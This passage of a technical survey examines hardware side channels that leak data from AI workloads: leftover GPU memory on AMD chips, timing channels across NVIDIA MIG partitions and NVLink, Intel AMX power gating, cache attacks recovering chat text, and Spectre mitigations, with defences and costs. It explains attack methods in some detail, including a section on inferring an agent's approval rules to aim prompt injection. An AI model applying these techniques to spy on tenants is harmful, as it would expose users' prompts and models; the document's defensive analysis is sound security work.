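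AMD's bulletins and the Linux documentation of the mode contain no measurements of the performance loss. Phoronix reported a claim in the patches that introduced the cleaner shader that it improves performance, which is hard to reconcile with AMD's warning. The best evidence of how much clearing slows a GPU is indirect. NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs appeared to clear local memory routinely, which suggests that clearing can be fast enough to leave on for everyone. Most of the slowdown from AMD's remedy therefore probably comes from making processes take turns.

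### Leftover data in registers and main memory

AMD's GPUs also left data in registers. *Whispering Pixels*, a paper by three researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, described how a malicious program could read pixel data that another program had left there. AMD responded in August 2024 and lists the flaw as CVE-2024-21969. AMD's description mentions only pixels, but a GPU running a language model keeps weights and activations in the same registers. The remedy is the same isolation mode, since its cleaner shader clears registers as well as local memory. As with LeftoverLocals, an administrator has to turn the mode on.

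A third flaw, CVE-2024-36353, let a malicious process read values that the Linux driver had failed to clear from the main memory, also called global memory, of a GPU it shared. In *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, a bulletin first published in February 2025, AMD credits Sorensen and two colleagues with reporting the flaw and thanks two other researchers for their report. The flaw mainly affected Radeon graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics. AMD lists its Instinct accelerators as unaffected and does not believe that the flaw affects products using ROCm. It could otherwise have been the most damaging of the three leaks, because main memory holds all of a model's weights, whereas local memory holds only a few megabytes at a time.

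AMD fixed this third flaw in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel and in its own May 2025 Linux driver. The bulletin mentions no special mode, so the updated drivers presumably clear main memory for everyone.

| Flaw | Where data remained | AMD's fix | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-4969 (LeftoverLocals) | Local memory | Isolation mode | No |
| CVE-2024-21969 | Registers | Isolation mode | No |
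| CVE-2024-36353 | Main memory | Updated Linux driver | Apparently yes |

The difference probably comes from how processes obtain each kind of memory. The driver allocates main memory, so it can clear a block before another process receives it, without interrupting other processes. Local memory and registers pass from one program to the next inside the GPU every time a kernel starts, and AMD's method of clearing them makes other processes wait.

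Incomplete clearing remained a problem for AMD in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) describes a flaw that AMD published in May, in which GPU firmware did not properly clean up registers that virtual machines share. It affects the MI210, MI300X and MI325X accelerators. To exploit it, an attacker needs administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, and cloud tenants usually have those rights. AMD lists version 8.2.0.K of its virtualisation driver as unaffected.

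## Timing channels between tenants on NVIDIA servers

Clearing memory stops a tenant from reading what another left behind, but the tenant can still notice when the other's work slows down their own. Researchers have used these delays to attack tenants on NVIDIA servers, in some cases even when each tenant had a separate MIG partition or GPU. The most detailed case is the leak between MIG partitions that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found on the GH200, NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module.

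### How the GH200 moves busy pages

The GH200's GPU can read the CPU's memory over a fast link without first copying the data into its own memory. This helps when a language model's stored intermediate results for a long text outgrow the GPU's memory. Reading from the CPU's memory is slower than reading from its own, so the module moves frequently used data closer to the GPU.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that 256 hardware counters each count the GPU's accesses to one 2-megabyte range of CPU memory. When a count reaches a threshold (256 by default), the hardware interrupts the NVIDIA driver on the CPU. The driver then moves the *page* (a 64-kilobyte block) that the GPU accessed last into GPU memory. The program can detect the move because its next reads from that page are faster.

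The 256 counters cover only 512 megabytes at a time, far less than the CPU's memory. When the GPU starts using a new range, that range takes over another range's counter, usually that of the least recently used one, and the old count is lost.

To show that all MIG partitions share these counters, the researchers had one process access a page until the page's count was just below the threshold. A second process, in another partition, then accessed several hundred pages of its own. When the first process made the last few accesses needed to reach the threshold, its page usually did not move, because the second process had taken over the counter. The results were the same with and without MIG.

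The partitions also share the driver, because tenants on the GH200 access them through containers. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs would give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not support them on Arm processors like the GH200's.

### From shared parts to channels

A sender and receiver can use the counters as a simple covert channel. The receiver brings one of its pages close to the threshold, pauses, and then makes the remaining accesses. To send a 1, the sender takes over the receiver's counter during the pause, so the page stays where it is. To send a 0, the sender does nothing and the page moves. This channel reached about 8,500 bits per second. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but also raised the error rate from 1.5% to about 5%.

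The driver creates a less reliable timing channel. It queues requests to move pages with other memory requests, and it may have to wait for locks. On an idle machine, a program can make 20 to 30 more accesses before its page moves, and another tenant's activity lengthens this delay. A sender who deliberately kept the driver busy transmitted about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of the runs succeeded.

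A spy can use both effects without a cooperating sender. By watching the counters, the researchers identified with 94% accuracy which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running. They had first changed those programs to keep their data in ordinary CPU memory, because a program that works entirely from GPU memory does not affect the counters. This attack would therefore probably not detect a model that fits in GPU memory.

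The driver delays reveal more, since every GPU program has to call the driver. By timing them, the spy process identified 25 sample GPU programs and 20 language models, with up to 94% accuracy for each set. It also identified 25 CPU programs with 89% accuracy while the victim left the GPU idle. The paper attributes this last result to a lock on a process's map of its own memory. That explanation seems incomplete, because the spy and the victim were separate processes, each with its own lock.

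None of the language models had more than about 3 billion weights. When the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. That test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, which an attacker would rarely see on a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

The estimate of text length also came from favourable conditions. The victim started a small model, Gemma 3 1B, answered one of 20 short prompts and shut down. The spy recognised the shutdown and inferred the total number of tokens in the prompt and reply. The model took almost 40 seconds to write 128 tokens, so the mean error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. If a production server wrote 50 tokens per second, the same timing error would be 75 tokens. Such a server also stays on between prompts, so the spy would need another way to recognise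 the end of a reply.

### Testing NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA said it did not treat the findings as a security issue because the leakage is coarse-grained and tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink.

The first reason is sound for stealing a large model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.12 trillion bits, which would take about 4.2 years to send at 8,500 bits per second. The attacker would also need a cooperating program that can already read the weights. But the same channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds. It could send an adapter of 20 million weights, which a company might have trained on top of a public model, in about ten hours.

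Coarse information can also be worth protecting. A spy with no accomplice needed only about 48 seconds of measurements to identify a language model. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper wanted stronger attacks, such as recovering a model's input or output. The researchers outlined a finer measurement but did not use it against a model. One counter covers 32 pages, so two tenants' pages can share it, and a spy could then estimate to within 5% how often the neighbouring tenant accessed memory.

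NVIDIA's second reason does not address the attack, because neither channel needs a shared link, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied. They measured delays in the driver's software that were far larger than any delay in the transfer. NVIDIA's premise is also doubtful on this hardware, because the link between the GH200's CPU and GPU is a form of NVLink, and two partitions of one GPU presumably both use it. NVIDIA may have meant only the links between GPUs, which older attacks targeted.

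### Spying across NVLink

NVLink lets a program on one GPU read another GPU's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied NVLink on the DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that data is cached on the GPU whose memory holds it, even when a different GPU requests it. A spy program on another GPU can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU, fill part of that GPU's cache, and time later reads to see which of its data the victim has pushed out.

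With this method, a spy program on one GPU identified six programs running on another with 99.91% accuracy. The researchers also monitored a small neural network during training. The average number of cache misses they recorded rose from 5,653 to 10,197 as they enlarged the network's hidden layer from 64 to 512 neurons. Two passes through the training data appeared as two phases in the recording. They used an otherwise idle machine and tested only four layer sizes.

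As a covert channel, the cache reportedly carried 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, but the figure may be a mistake for megabits. The channel used four groups of cache lines, and one remote read in the same experiments took at least 630 clock cycles, or nearly half a microsecond. If each read of a group gives one bit, the four groups together could carry at most about 9 million bits per second, less than a third of the reported rate. Sending the 70-billion-weight model would take a little over three days at 3.95 megabits per second. At 3.95 megabytes per second, it would take only about ten hours, and "coarse-grained" would be a poor description.

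In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues observed traffic on the NVLink connection itself, following their early report, *Beyond the Bridge* (2024). When two programs send data over the same NVLink, each delays the other. Even another program's 4-byte transfer slowed the spy's transfer by more than 10%. A covert channel using these delays reached about 70,600 bits per second with a 4.8% error rate. NVLink also has performance counters that include other users' traffic, but a spy can read them only on machines where the driver does not restrict access.

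This leak matters for training on several GPUs. In the common *data-parallel* method, each GPU trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the GPUs exchange corrections to the weights after every step. The volume of this traffic grows with the number of weights, and its timing follows the training steps. Zhang and colleagues trained ten small or well-known models in this way and tried to distinguish them and eight scientific programs from one another. They measured their classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 100% that penalises both missed and false identifications. Using timing alone, the classifiers scored 97% on a Google Cloud machine when the victim used two GPUs, but 73% when it used eight. The researchers did not try to recover layer sizes.

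A large training run usually fills whole servers, which leaves an attacker no GPU on the same links. The risk is greater for smaller jobs that use two or four of a server's eight GPUs. The evidence comes from two old GPU generations, the P100 and V100, and the researchers did not test NVSwitch, which connects the GPUs in later servers.

NVIDIA says that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, which would prevent both of these attacks if cloud operators follow that rule. Zhang and colleagues showed the risk of not following it by placing a victim and a spy in separate virtual machines whose GPUs were connected by a link that neither was using. The spy's NVLink counters still reflected the victim's traffic elsewhere, well enough to identify, with an F1 score of 89%, which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering. The machine was in Google's cloud, but the researchers had rented all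 four of its GPUs and set up both virtual machines themselves, so the experiment does not show that Google puts different customers on linked GPUs.

### Separate GPUs that share host memory

Tenants can leak information to each other even without NVLink. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a channel between separate GPUs that both use the host computer's memory.

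A GPU reaches host memory through an *IOMMU*, a unit that translates the addresses a device uses and blocks its access to memory not assigned to it. The IOMMU stores recent translations and looks up the rest in tables in host memory. A GPU that writes to many different pages therefore causes many lookups, which compete with other tenants' reads at the *memory controller*, the circuit that serves all requests to one bank of memory. A spy can detect this competition just by timing reads of his own data.

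Several controls support this explanation. A victim that wrote across a large region of memory slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while one that reused a small region at the same transfer rate barely affected them. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned off the IOMMU's translation and came back when they turned it on again. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, a victim slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both were on the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they were on different ones.

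The covert channel is slow, carrying 20 bits per second with few or no errors. The table compares it with the faster channels, assuming no errors and a cooperating sender that can already read the secret.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | Adapter, 20 million weights | Model, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote GPU cache (Dutta and colleagues) | 31.6 million, as reported | Under 1 millisecond | 10 seconds | 10 hours |
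| NVLink delays (Zhang and colleagues) | 70,600 | 4 milliseconds | 76 minutes | 6 months |
| GH200 counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 | 30 milliseconds | 10 hours | 4.2 years |
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 6 months | 1,800 years |

Despite its low rate, the host-memory channel can reveal something about what users ask. Song and colleagues measured how long a language model on another GPU kept writing to host memory and used this to estimate the length of each reply. The estimates put the replies almost exactly in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would be perfect). Reply length can also reveal refusals, because some models refuse forbidden requests in a sentence or two but answer permitted ones at length. For one small model, the spy could tell refusals from answers without seeing any text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.955 (guessing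 would give 0.5).

Both figures are best cases. The correlation of 0.99 applies to replies whose length the researchers had fixed, and only when the spy could separate one request from the next, which was possible for six of nine newly started victims. When the researchers let the model end its replies normally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On a larger model from the same family, the spy could recognise refusals in two of three attempts, with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.82. The method did not work reliably on Llama-3.1-8B, and it failed on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden requests at full length.

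The attack also needs a victim that writes steadily to host memory, as some models do when they are too large for the GPU and keep part of their weights on the host. Song and colleagues tried four configurations of vLLM, a widely used server program, with an add-on that stores intermediate results in host memory. This setup wrote in short bursts, and the spy did no better than chance. The spy also had trouble telling apart requests less than about a second apart. A private model that answers one user at a time would therefore be a better target than a busy commercial service. The researchers planned to inform hardware and cloud vendors but reported no completed disclosure.

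### Within and between MIG partitions

MIG does not protect programs in the same partition from each other. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this to spy on an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as e-mail or a file system. Operators often give an agent hidden instructions on whether to ask for approval before consequential actions. An attacker who plants malicious commands in web pages would want to know which agents act without asking.

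The agent's model was a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The hidden instructions influenced which experts the model selected, and the victim's software ran each expert separately, so the selection affected the timing. The GPU alternated between the victim's work and the spy's, and the spy timed his own kernels to see how long the victim's turns lasted. He identified which of two approval rules was active with 94% balanced accuracy, even though he started measuring only after the model had processed the instructions.

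The test conditions favored the spy. He knew both candidate rules, the model and each task, and had recorded the same tasks under both rules beforehand. No other program used the GPU. His measurements tripled the agent's typical response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Software that runs the selected experts together in a fixed sequence may leak less. Making programs take turns, as AMD's isolation mode does, would probably not help, because the spy measures those turns.

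The GH200's counters are one of several weak points between partitions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues list earlier attacks that crossed MIG's boundaries. One used a store of recent address translations that all partitions share, and another used leakage between the caches that MIG does separate. A third, MIGraine, used delays in the handling of page faults and worked even when each partition belonged to a different virtual GPU. Fu and colleagues also used a cooperating sender to pass data from one partition to another through the power reading for the whole board. MIG is good at preventing one tenant from reading another's memory or taking his share of the GPU, but it does not hide when a neighbour is active or, in many cases, what kind of work he is doing.

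### Defences and what they cost

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating the partitions from each other in the driver, but they do not test either remedy or estimate its cost. Separate counters would require a new chip. Virtual GPUs would separate the drivers if NVIDIA supported them on Arm, but MIGraine suggests that the delays might then reappear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs. Turning off the automatic movement of pages would presumably close the counter channel on existing hardware, but it would slow access to data that stays in CPU memory.

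The other teams tested some of their proposals, but mostly measured the protection and not the slowdown.

| Defence | Effect on the spy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading NVLink counters at most once a second (Zhang and colleagues) | Still identified 50 characters with an F1 score above 40%, against 2% for guessing | Not measured; less useful to developers |
| Blocking NVLink counters (Zhang and colleagues) | Still scored above 83% from timing | Not measured; developers lose the counters |
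| Separate memory controllers (Song and colleagues) | Delay fell from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds | Not measured; limits where tenants can run |
| Padding the victim's memory use to 256 mebibytes (Song and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47, about the same as guessing | Extra memory traffic; slowdown not measured |

A 2018 proposal would limit how often programs can read performance counters. Limiting them to one reading per second, as in the test, would make the counters nearly useless to developers, and the spy would still guess far better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also considered taking precise clocks away from users, but an attacker can build a substitute.

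Fu and colleagues tested two ways of hiding the approval rule. In one, they padded the experts' work to a constant pattern, which defeated their classifiers but added activity on the chip. In the other, they moved the rule from the model to a separate trusted program that checks each proposed action. The model's timing then no longer revealed the rule, but the program needs reliable information about what each action does and who authorised it, which is hard to supply for an agent with many tools.

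Giving a tenant the whole machine would stop all of these attacks, because each requires the attacker to run code on the same server. None of the papers measures the cost, which depends on how much of the machine the tenant can use. A customer who needs one of seven partitions on a GH200 would leave about 86% of the GPU idle, and one who needs one of a server's eight GPUs would leave seven idle, while a company that trains on all eight would leave none idle. On a server with two processors, an operator could instead give each tenant one processor with its memory and GPUs. This would close the host-memory channel for half the price, as long as no NVLink connects the two halves.

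## Leakage through the host processor

A tenant with exclusive use of a GPU still depends on the host machine. GPUs that share host memory delay each other, and the host's processor (CPU) converts the user's text into tokens and the model's tokens back into text. On some machines, the CPU runs the whole model. Researchers have found leaks in the CPU's matrix unit, which powers down between uses, and in its cache, which holds recently used data.

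### Power gating in Intel's matrix unit

*Power gating* means cutting power to part of a chip while it is idle. This saves energy, but the part takes time to wake up, so a program that times its own work can tell whether the part was used recently. The researcher Darsh Asher said in ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* that almost every major company uses power gating in its CPUs.

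Asher's team studied Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit in the cores of Intel's Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. In *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), they timed a single AMX multiplication after pauses of different lengths. Right after use, it took about 50 clock cycles. After progressively longer pauses, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles, the last of which is about 10 microseconds. Intel had not documented these delays. They remained when the researchers fixed the processor's frequency, turned off its ordinary sleep states or multiplied different numbers, so the team attributed them to AMX's own power management. The delays also appeared inside SGX enclaves, which Intel designed to protect a program from the machine's operator.

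A spy can exploit the delay by running a program on the same core as the model, with the operating system switching between the two. After the model's turn, the spy runs one multiplication and times it. If it is fast, the model used AMX recently. The spy sees none of the model's data or answers, so he learns something only if the model's use of AMX depends on its input.

### Inferring training data and the choice of expert

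An *early-exit* model stops after a few layers if it is already confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an early stop suggests that the input was in the training data. Working this out is called *membership inference*, and it could reveal that a company trained its model on someone's medical records or a copyrighted book. Developers can hide the model's confidence scores and add idle instructions so that every answer takes equally long. Neither measure stops GATEBLEED, because AMX still powers down while the idle instructions run.

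A mixture-of-experts model can leak in the same way if some experts use AMX for longer than others. The researchers tested both types of model on a server with a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor.

| What the spy inferred | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model stopped early | Six-layer network for handwritten digits | 99.7% |
| Which of two experts ran | Experts differing by 8 or more layers | 100% |
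| Which of two experts ran | Experts differing by 4 layers | 82% |
| Which of two experts ran | Experts differing by 2 layers | 46% |
| Whether a text was in the training data | 24-layer language model that could stop after layer 12 | 81% |

The perfect score for experts is weak evidence about common models because the experts tested differed in size. The larger expert had 24 layers and the smaller one between 10 and 22. When the difference was only two layers, the spy did no better than guessing. The paper presents this design as similar to Mixtral, a public mixture-of-experts model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size. A follow-up article, *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), describes the results for experts and membership as upper bounds. It also notes that the code patterns found in popular AI libraries, where an input determines how much AMX runs, are necessary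 for an attack but not sufficient.

The membership result is also weaker than it looks. The spy recognised 78% of the training texts but wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If he tested 10,000 texts, 100 of them from the training data, he would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 1,584, so fewer than 5% of the flagged texts would be training data. The follow-up article calls the model a "billion-param" language model, but the dimensions in the original paper give only about 9 million weights, not counting the table of tokens. According to the follow-up, the training set had 784 sentences, which a model of this size could largely memorise. A large model that sees most of its training text once would probably show a smaller difference in confidence.

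### Intel's response and the price of a fix

The researchers discussed the flaw with Intel from May 2023 to May 2024. They report that Intel confirmed the findings and that in June 2024 the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update, marked critical, against the variants that use the deepest power states. The smaller delays presumably remain. The researchers mention no CVE and no fix from Intel, although one of them worked at Intel Labs, which also helped fund the research.

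NC State (2025), where most of the team works, says redesigned hardware will take years to reach users. Until then, the processor or the operating system can hide the delays. The table combines the estimates in *GateBleed* with one for dummy operations from a poster (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2026).

| Remedy | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully powered | 12% | None |
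| Hold AMX in the first power-saving state | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold AMX in the second power-saving state | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep AMX in the deepest state | None | 35% |
| Reset AMX when the core changes programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset AMX when the core changes programs, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |
| Add dummy AMX operations to the model's code | 8–12% | Not given |

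The first four remedies give every multiplication the same delay, whatever ran before it. Resetting AMX between programs instead ensures that the spy always finds the unit cold, while a model that keeps the core for a long time can still use it at full speed. The researchers consider this the most practical option. The poster describes dummy operations as only a partial defence.

The 12% figure for keeping AMX powered is hard to reconcile with another measurement in the paper, in which the processor drew 142.08 watts with AMX warm and 138.49 watts with it in the deepest state, a difference of only 2.6%. The two figures may have different baselines, but operators should measure the extra power draw on their own servers before rejecting the remedy because of it.

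An operator could also reserve cores for the model server, though this wastes capacity whenever those cores are idle. It should stop the local attack, since the spy has to run on the same core, but not an attacker who measures the server's response time over a network. The researchers used AMX in this way to transmit data obtained through Spectre, an attack on processors that execute instructions speculatively, at about one bit every 15 seconds.

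The problem may not be limited to Intel. NC State reports that preliminary tests found similar power-gating patterns on NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

### Reading a conversation from the embedding table

The CPU's cache can reveal the text of a conversation. A language model has an *embedding table*, with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Whenever a token enters the model, the program looks up that token's row, and the CPU keeps a copy in the cache. An attacker who can tell which row the program read can identify the token.

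Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, exploited the way many programs load a model. To save time and memory, these programs work directly from the model file, and the operating system keeps one copy in memory for all programs that open it. An attacker who opens the file therefore shares the embedding table with the victim. Using a technique called *Flush+Reload*, the attacker removes the table's rows from the cache, waits, and times how long each takes to read. A fast read means that another program, presumably the victim's, has used the row in the meantime.

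The model feeds each token of its reply back into itself, so the reply leaks in order. It looks up the prompt's tokens in the embedding table almost simultaneously, so the spy gets them as a jumbled list. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct errors in the recovered reply, using the steady timing of its tokens, and another to put the prompt back in order, using the reply as context. The spy needed no special privileges and did not have to query the victim's model.

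The main tests used five public models with about 3 to 10 billion weights, running in llama.cpp on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. Measured character by character, the recovered replies were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%. For prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity fell to about a third, because a long list of tokens can be ordered in far more ways. In shorter tests, the attack also worked on two other Intel processors and against all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU. When a GPU ran the model, the attack still worked against the nine programs that did the embedding lookup on the CPU, but not against Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did it on the GPU.

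The paper also reports that the meaning of 99.9% of prompts leaked, but its measure of success is generous. In one test, the researchers guessed each prompt from the recovered reply alone, without the cache data on the prompt. Character similarity fell from 76.2% to 55.2%, yet 95.8% of the guesses still counted as successes, compared with 99.7% with the cache data.

### Reading replies as the CPU turns them into text

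In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) attacked a different table, the *decode table*. A model outputs each token as a number, and the decode table maps that number to a piece of text. This lookup, called *detokenization*, normally happens on the CPU even if everything else runs on a GPU.

The spy cannot access the victim's decode table, but he shares the library code that reads it. He uses Flush+Reload on this code to detect when a lookup begins. To find out which entry the victim read, he uses *Prime+Probe*, the cruder method behind the cache attack across NVLink. Here it shows which of the 64 sections of the core's smallest cache the victim disturbed. For this, the spy must run on the same core at the same time as the victim, which is possible on processors whose cores each run two programs at once (*simultaneous multithreading*).

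With 64 sections, about 500 tokens share each section in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 2,000 in a vocabulary of 128,000. A single measurement therefore identified the token less than 1% of the time. The researchers sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into plausible text. To learn the groups, the spy first has to send his own prompts to the victim's server, and he has to do this again whenever the server restarts. In one test, 250 repetitive prompts were enough and took about six minutes, while ordinary prompts took about three hours.

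The table shows how many replies the researchers counted as recovered. The ranges cover two tokenizer libraries and two machines with older Intel processors, a laptop and a desktop.

| Test | Part of the reply | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | First 32 tokens | 55–62% | 26–45% |
| General chat | All | 84–87% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | All | 90–93% | 60–81% |
| Program code | All | 88–96% | 49–87% |
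| General chat, newer Intel processor | First 32 tokens | 38% | 32% |
| OpenClaw, an AI agent, in live use | First 32 tokens | 30% | Not tested |

The live test with OpenClaw is the most realistic. For the main tests, the researchers recorded each token's cache trace separately and combined these recordings to match existing replies. Their scoring was also lenient, since they instructed the language model that judged the results to accept partial or noisy text on the same topic. It passed a reply about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome that the attack had turned into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. By a stricter standard, the attack in the best general-chat setup recovered 18% of openings exactly and about a quarter of whole replies with at most 10% of the characters wrong.

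Weiss and colleagues say their attack applies more widely than that of Gao and colleagues, because a model that fits on the GPU may do its embedding lookups there. However, nine of the ten programs that Gao and colleagues studied did these lookups on the CPU by default. Where both attacks are possible, the one on the embedding table is much more accurate and also reveals the prompt.

Both papers assume that the victim runs a model on their own computer and has installed a malicious application. On many desktops, such an application could read the victim's saved chats directly. The side channel is more useful to an attacker whose program runs under another account or in a restricted environment, though the restrictions may also block access to the model file.

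### A lookup that reads every entry

Gao and colleagues reported their findings to software developers and were working with them on mitigations at the time of publication. Weiss and colleagues informed the maintainers of llama.cpp and Hugging Face, among others. Neither paper reports a finished fix.

Gao and colleagues suggest giving each program its own copy of the model. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used almost 32% more memory when several copies of the model ran at once. The protection can also fail if the operating system merges identical blocks of memory to save space. Gao and colleagues prefer to restrict which programs may share the model file, but did not measure how that affects performance. Weiss and colleagues suggest shuffling the decode table while the server runs, but a spy needs only six minutes to learn a new layout and could keep up with occasional shuffling.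 Turning off simultaneous multithreading would block their attack completely, but they cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%.

Cryptographers have a more direct remedy that neither team proposes. A program can read every entry in the table for each lookup and keep only the one it needs. Its memory accesses then no longer depend on the data, so the cache looks the same whichever token the model produced.

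The slowdown from reading a whole table depends on the table's size. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models in the study by Gao and colleagues, has about 32,000 tokens. If each entry in its decode table takes up 32 bytes, the table is about 1 megabyte. The memory in their test computer can deliver about 51 gigabytes per second, so reading the table would take about 0.02 milliseconds. The model generated a token roughly every 10 milliseconds, so this would slow it by about 0.2%. The embedding table has 3,072 numbers per token and takes up about 197 megabytes at two bytes per number. Reading all of it would take almost 4 milliseconds and slow the model by more than a third. Moving that lookup to the GPU, as Transformers does, would slow the model less.

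The rewritten routine would also have to treat all entries alike after the lookup. If it copied only as many characters as the token contains, the length of the copy could reveal something about the token. The spy could still count the tokens in a reply by watching when the routine runs.

### Changing the chip or changing the program

Keeping AMX powered protects every program on the processor, even if its owner doesn't know about GATEBLEED. But a server that runs only ordinary models, which do the same work for every input, would use more power and gain little. The remedy also has to come from a chip or server maker, and Lenovo's update doesn't protect servers from other companies.

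A rewritten lookup slows only the model server, and its developers can add it without Intel's help. Many applications could adopt it quickly because they rely on the same two tokenizer libraries. But it protects only one table, so the embedding lookup needs its own fix. Neither change would affect the timing of AMX.

Rewriting the model's code to hide its use of AMX slows the model much more. A model that normally runs 2 of its 16 experts for each token would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results, which could take up to eight times as long. Kalyanapu and colleagues therefore suggest that future chips let the operating system or compiler choose how AMX saves power. A server could then keep the unit powered on for a sensitive early-exit model and let it power down for everything else.

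## Spectre mitigations in Intel's GPU software and in Linux

In 2025, Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed to drop protections against Spectre from the software that runs programs on Intel GPUs. Spectre is a family of processor attacks that researchers published in 2018. The protections had applied to every program that used the software, even those that handled no secrets. That year, Linux developers also gave administrators a way to keep only the processor protections that a particular machine needs.

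### How discarded work leaks data

A processor often has to choose between two paths in a program before the data that determines the right one has arrived from memory. It guesses and carries on, a technique called *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded after guessing stays in the cache.

The first variant of Spectre exploits a check on a memory access. Suppose a program checks that a list entry exists before reading it. The attacker requests valid entries until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then requests one far beyond the end of the list. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever secret is stored there and uses its value to choose the next location to load. The attacker then times reads from the possible locations, and the fast read reveals the value.

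The second variant exploits *indirect branches*, jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor guesses the destination from earlier jumps. An attacker who influences these guesses can make the victim program briefly run some of its own code that leaks data. The Linux kernel documentation page *Spectre Side Channels* lists vulnerable processors from Intel, AMD, IBM, Arm and Apple, among others. The cache attacks on model servers do not depend on speculation, so Spectre protections would not stop them.

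### What Intel's software contained

Intel's Compute Runtime is the driver software behind OpenCL and Level Zero, two interfaces that AI frameworks and other programs use to run kernels on Intel GPUs. The runtime is a library that runs on the CPU, inside the process of the program that uses it, and it prepares each kernel and sends it to the GPU. Canonical calls the protections "GPU Spectre mitigations" in its change log, but they probably protected this CPU code rather than anything on the GPU.

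A build log for a 2020 version of the runtime from DragonFly BSD, a Unix-like operating system, supports this reading. The build tested whether the compiler could replace indirect branches and function returns with *thunks*, short sequences of instructions. The best-known thunk, the *retpoline*, keeps the processor's speculative execution in a harmless loop until the program has worked out the real destination. This blocks the second variant of Spectre but slows every such jump.

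Anyone compiling the runtime can leave out the protections with the `NEO_DISABLE_MITIGATIONS` setting. According to Fudzilla, Intel was already doing this for the prebuilt versions it published on GitHub, so some users had been running the software without them before Canonical's change.

### The decision to remove them

Canonical gave its reasons in a bug report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). Intel's and Canonical's security teams had agreed that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that the runtime's own protections added too little security to justify the slowdown. A warning in the runtime's build would alert people who used modified kernels without the Spectre patches.

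The decision accepts some risk in return for faster computation. Canonical knew of no exploits that the change would enable, but Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports that the company acknowledged an unknown risk. The absence of known exploits is only moderate evidence of safety, since researchers may have had little reason to attack this library. Security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision because Spectre attacks are difficult to get working and rarely yield useful data, and attackers have much easier ways into a system.

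Canonical removed Spectre protections only from the Compute Runtime, and its argument for doing so depends on the kernel keeping its own. His headline could give the impression that Ubuntu had turned off all its Spectre protections.

The change first reached Ubuntu 25.10, then in development, as McKee (2025) recorded on 6 June in *intel-compute-runtime 24.52.32224.13-0ubuntu4 (Accepted)*. On 2 July, McKee announced the same change for Ubuntu 24.04 and 25.04, in the area where Ubuntu tests updates before general release. Debian's development version followed in August (Aaltonen, 2025, *Accepted intel-compute-runtime 25.27.34303.9-2 (source) into unstable*). Gentoo (2025), a Linux distribution whose users usually compile their own software, kept the protections by default and let users remove them with a build option.

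### The claimed gain of 20%

According to the bug report, programs that use OpenCL or Level Zero would perform "up to 20%" better. PC Gamer traces the figure to this report in *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* and expects little effect on games, which generally use other interfaces. It is unclear who measured the gain, on which GPU and with which programs. Nothing links the figure to an AI model, so it does not show how much faster language models now run on Intel GPUs.

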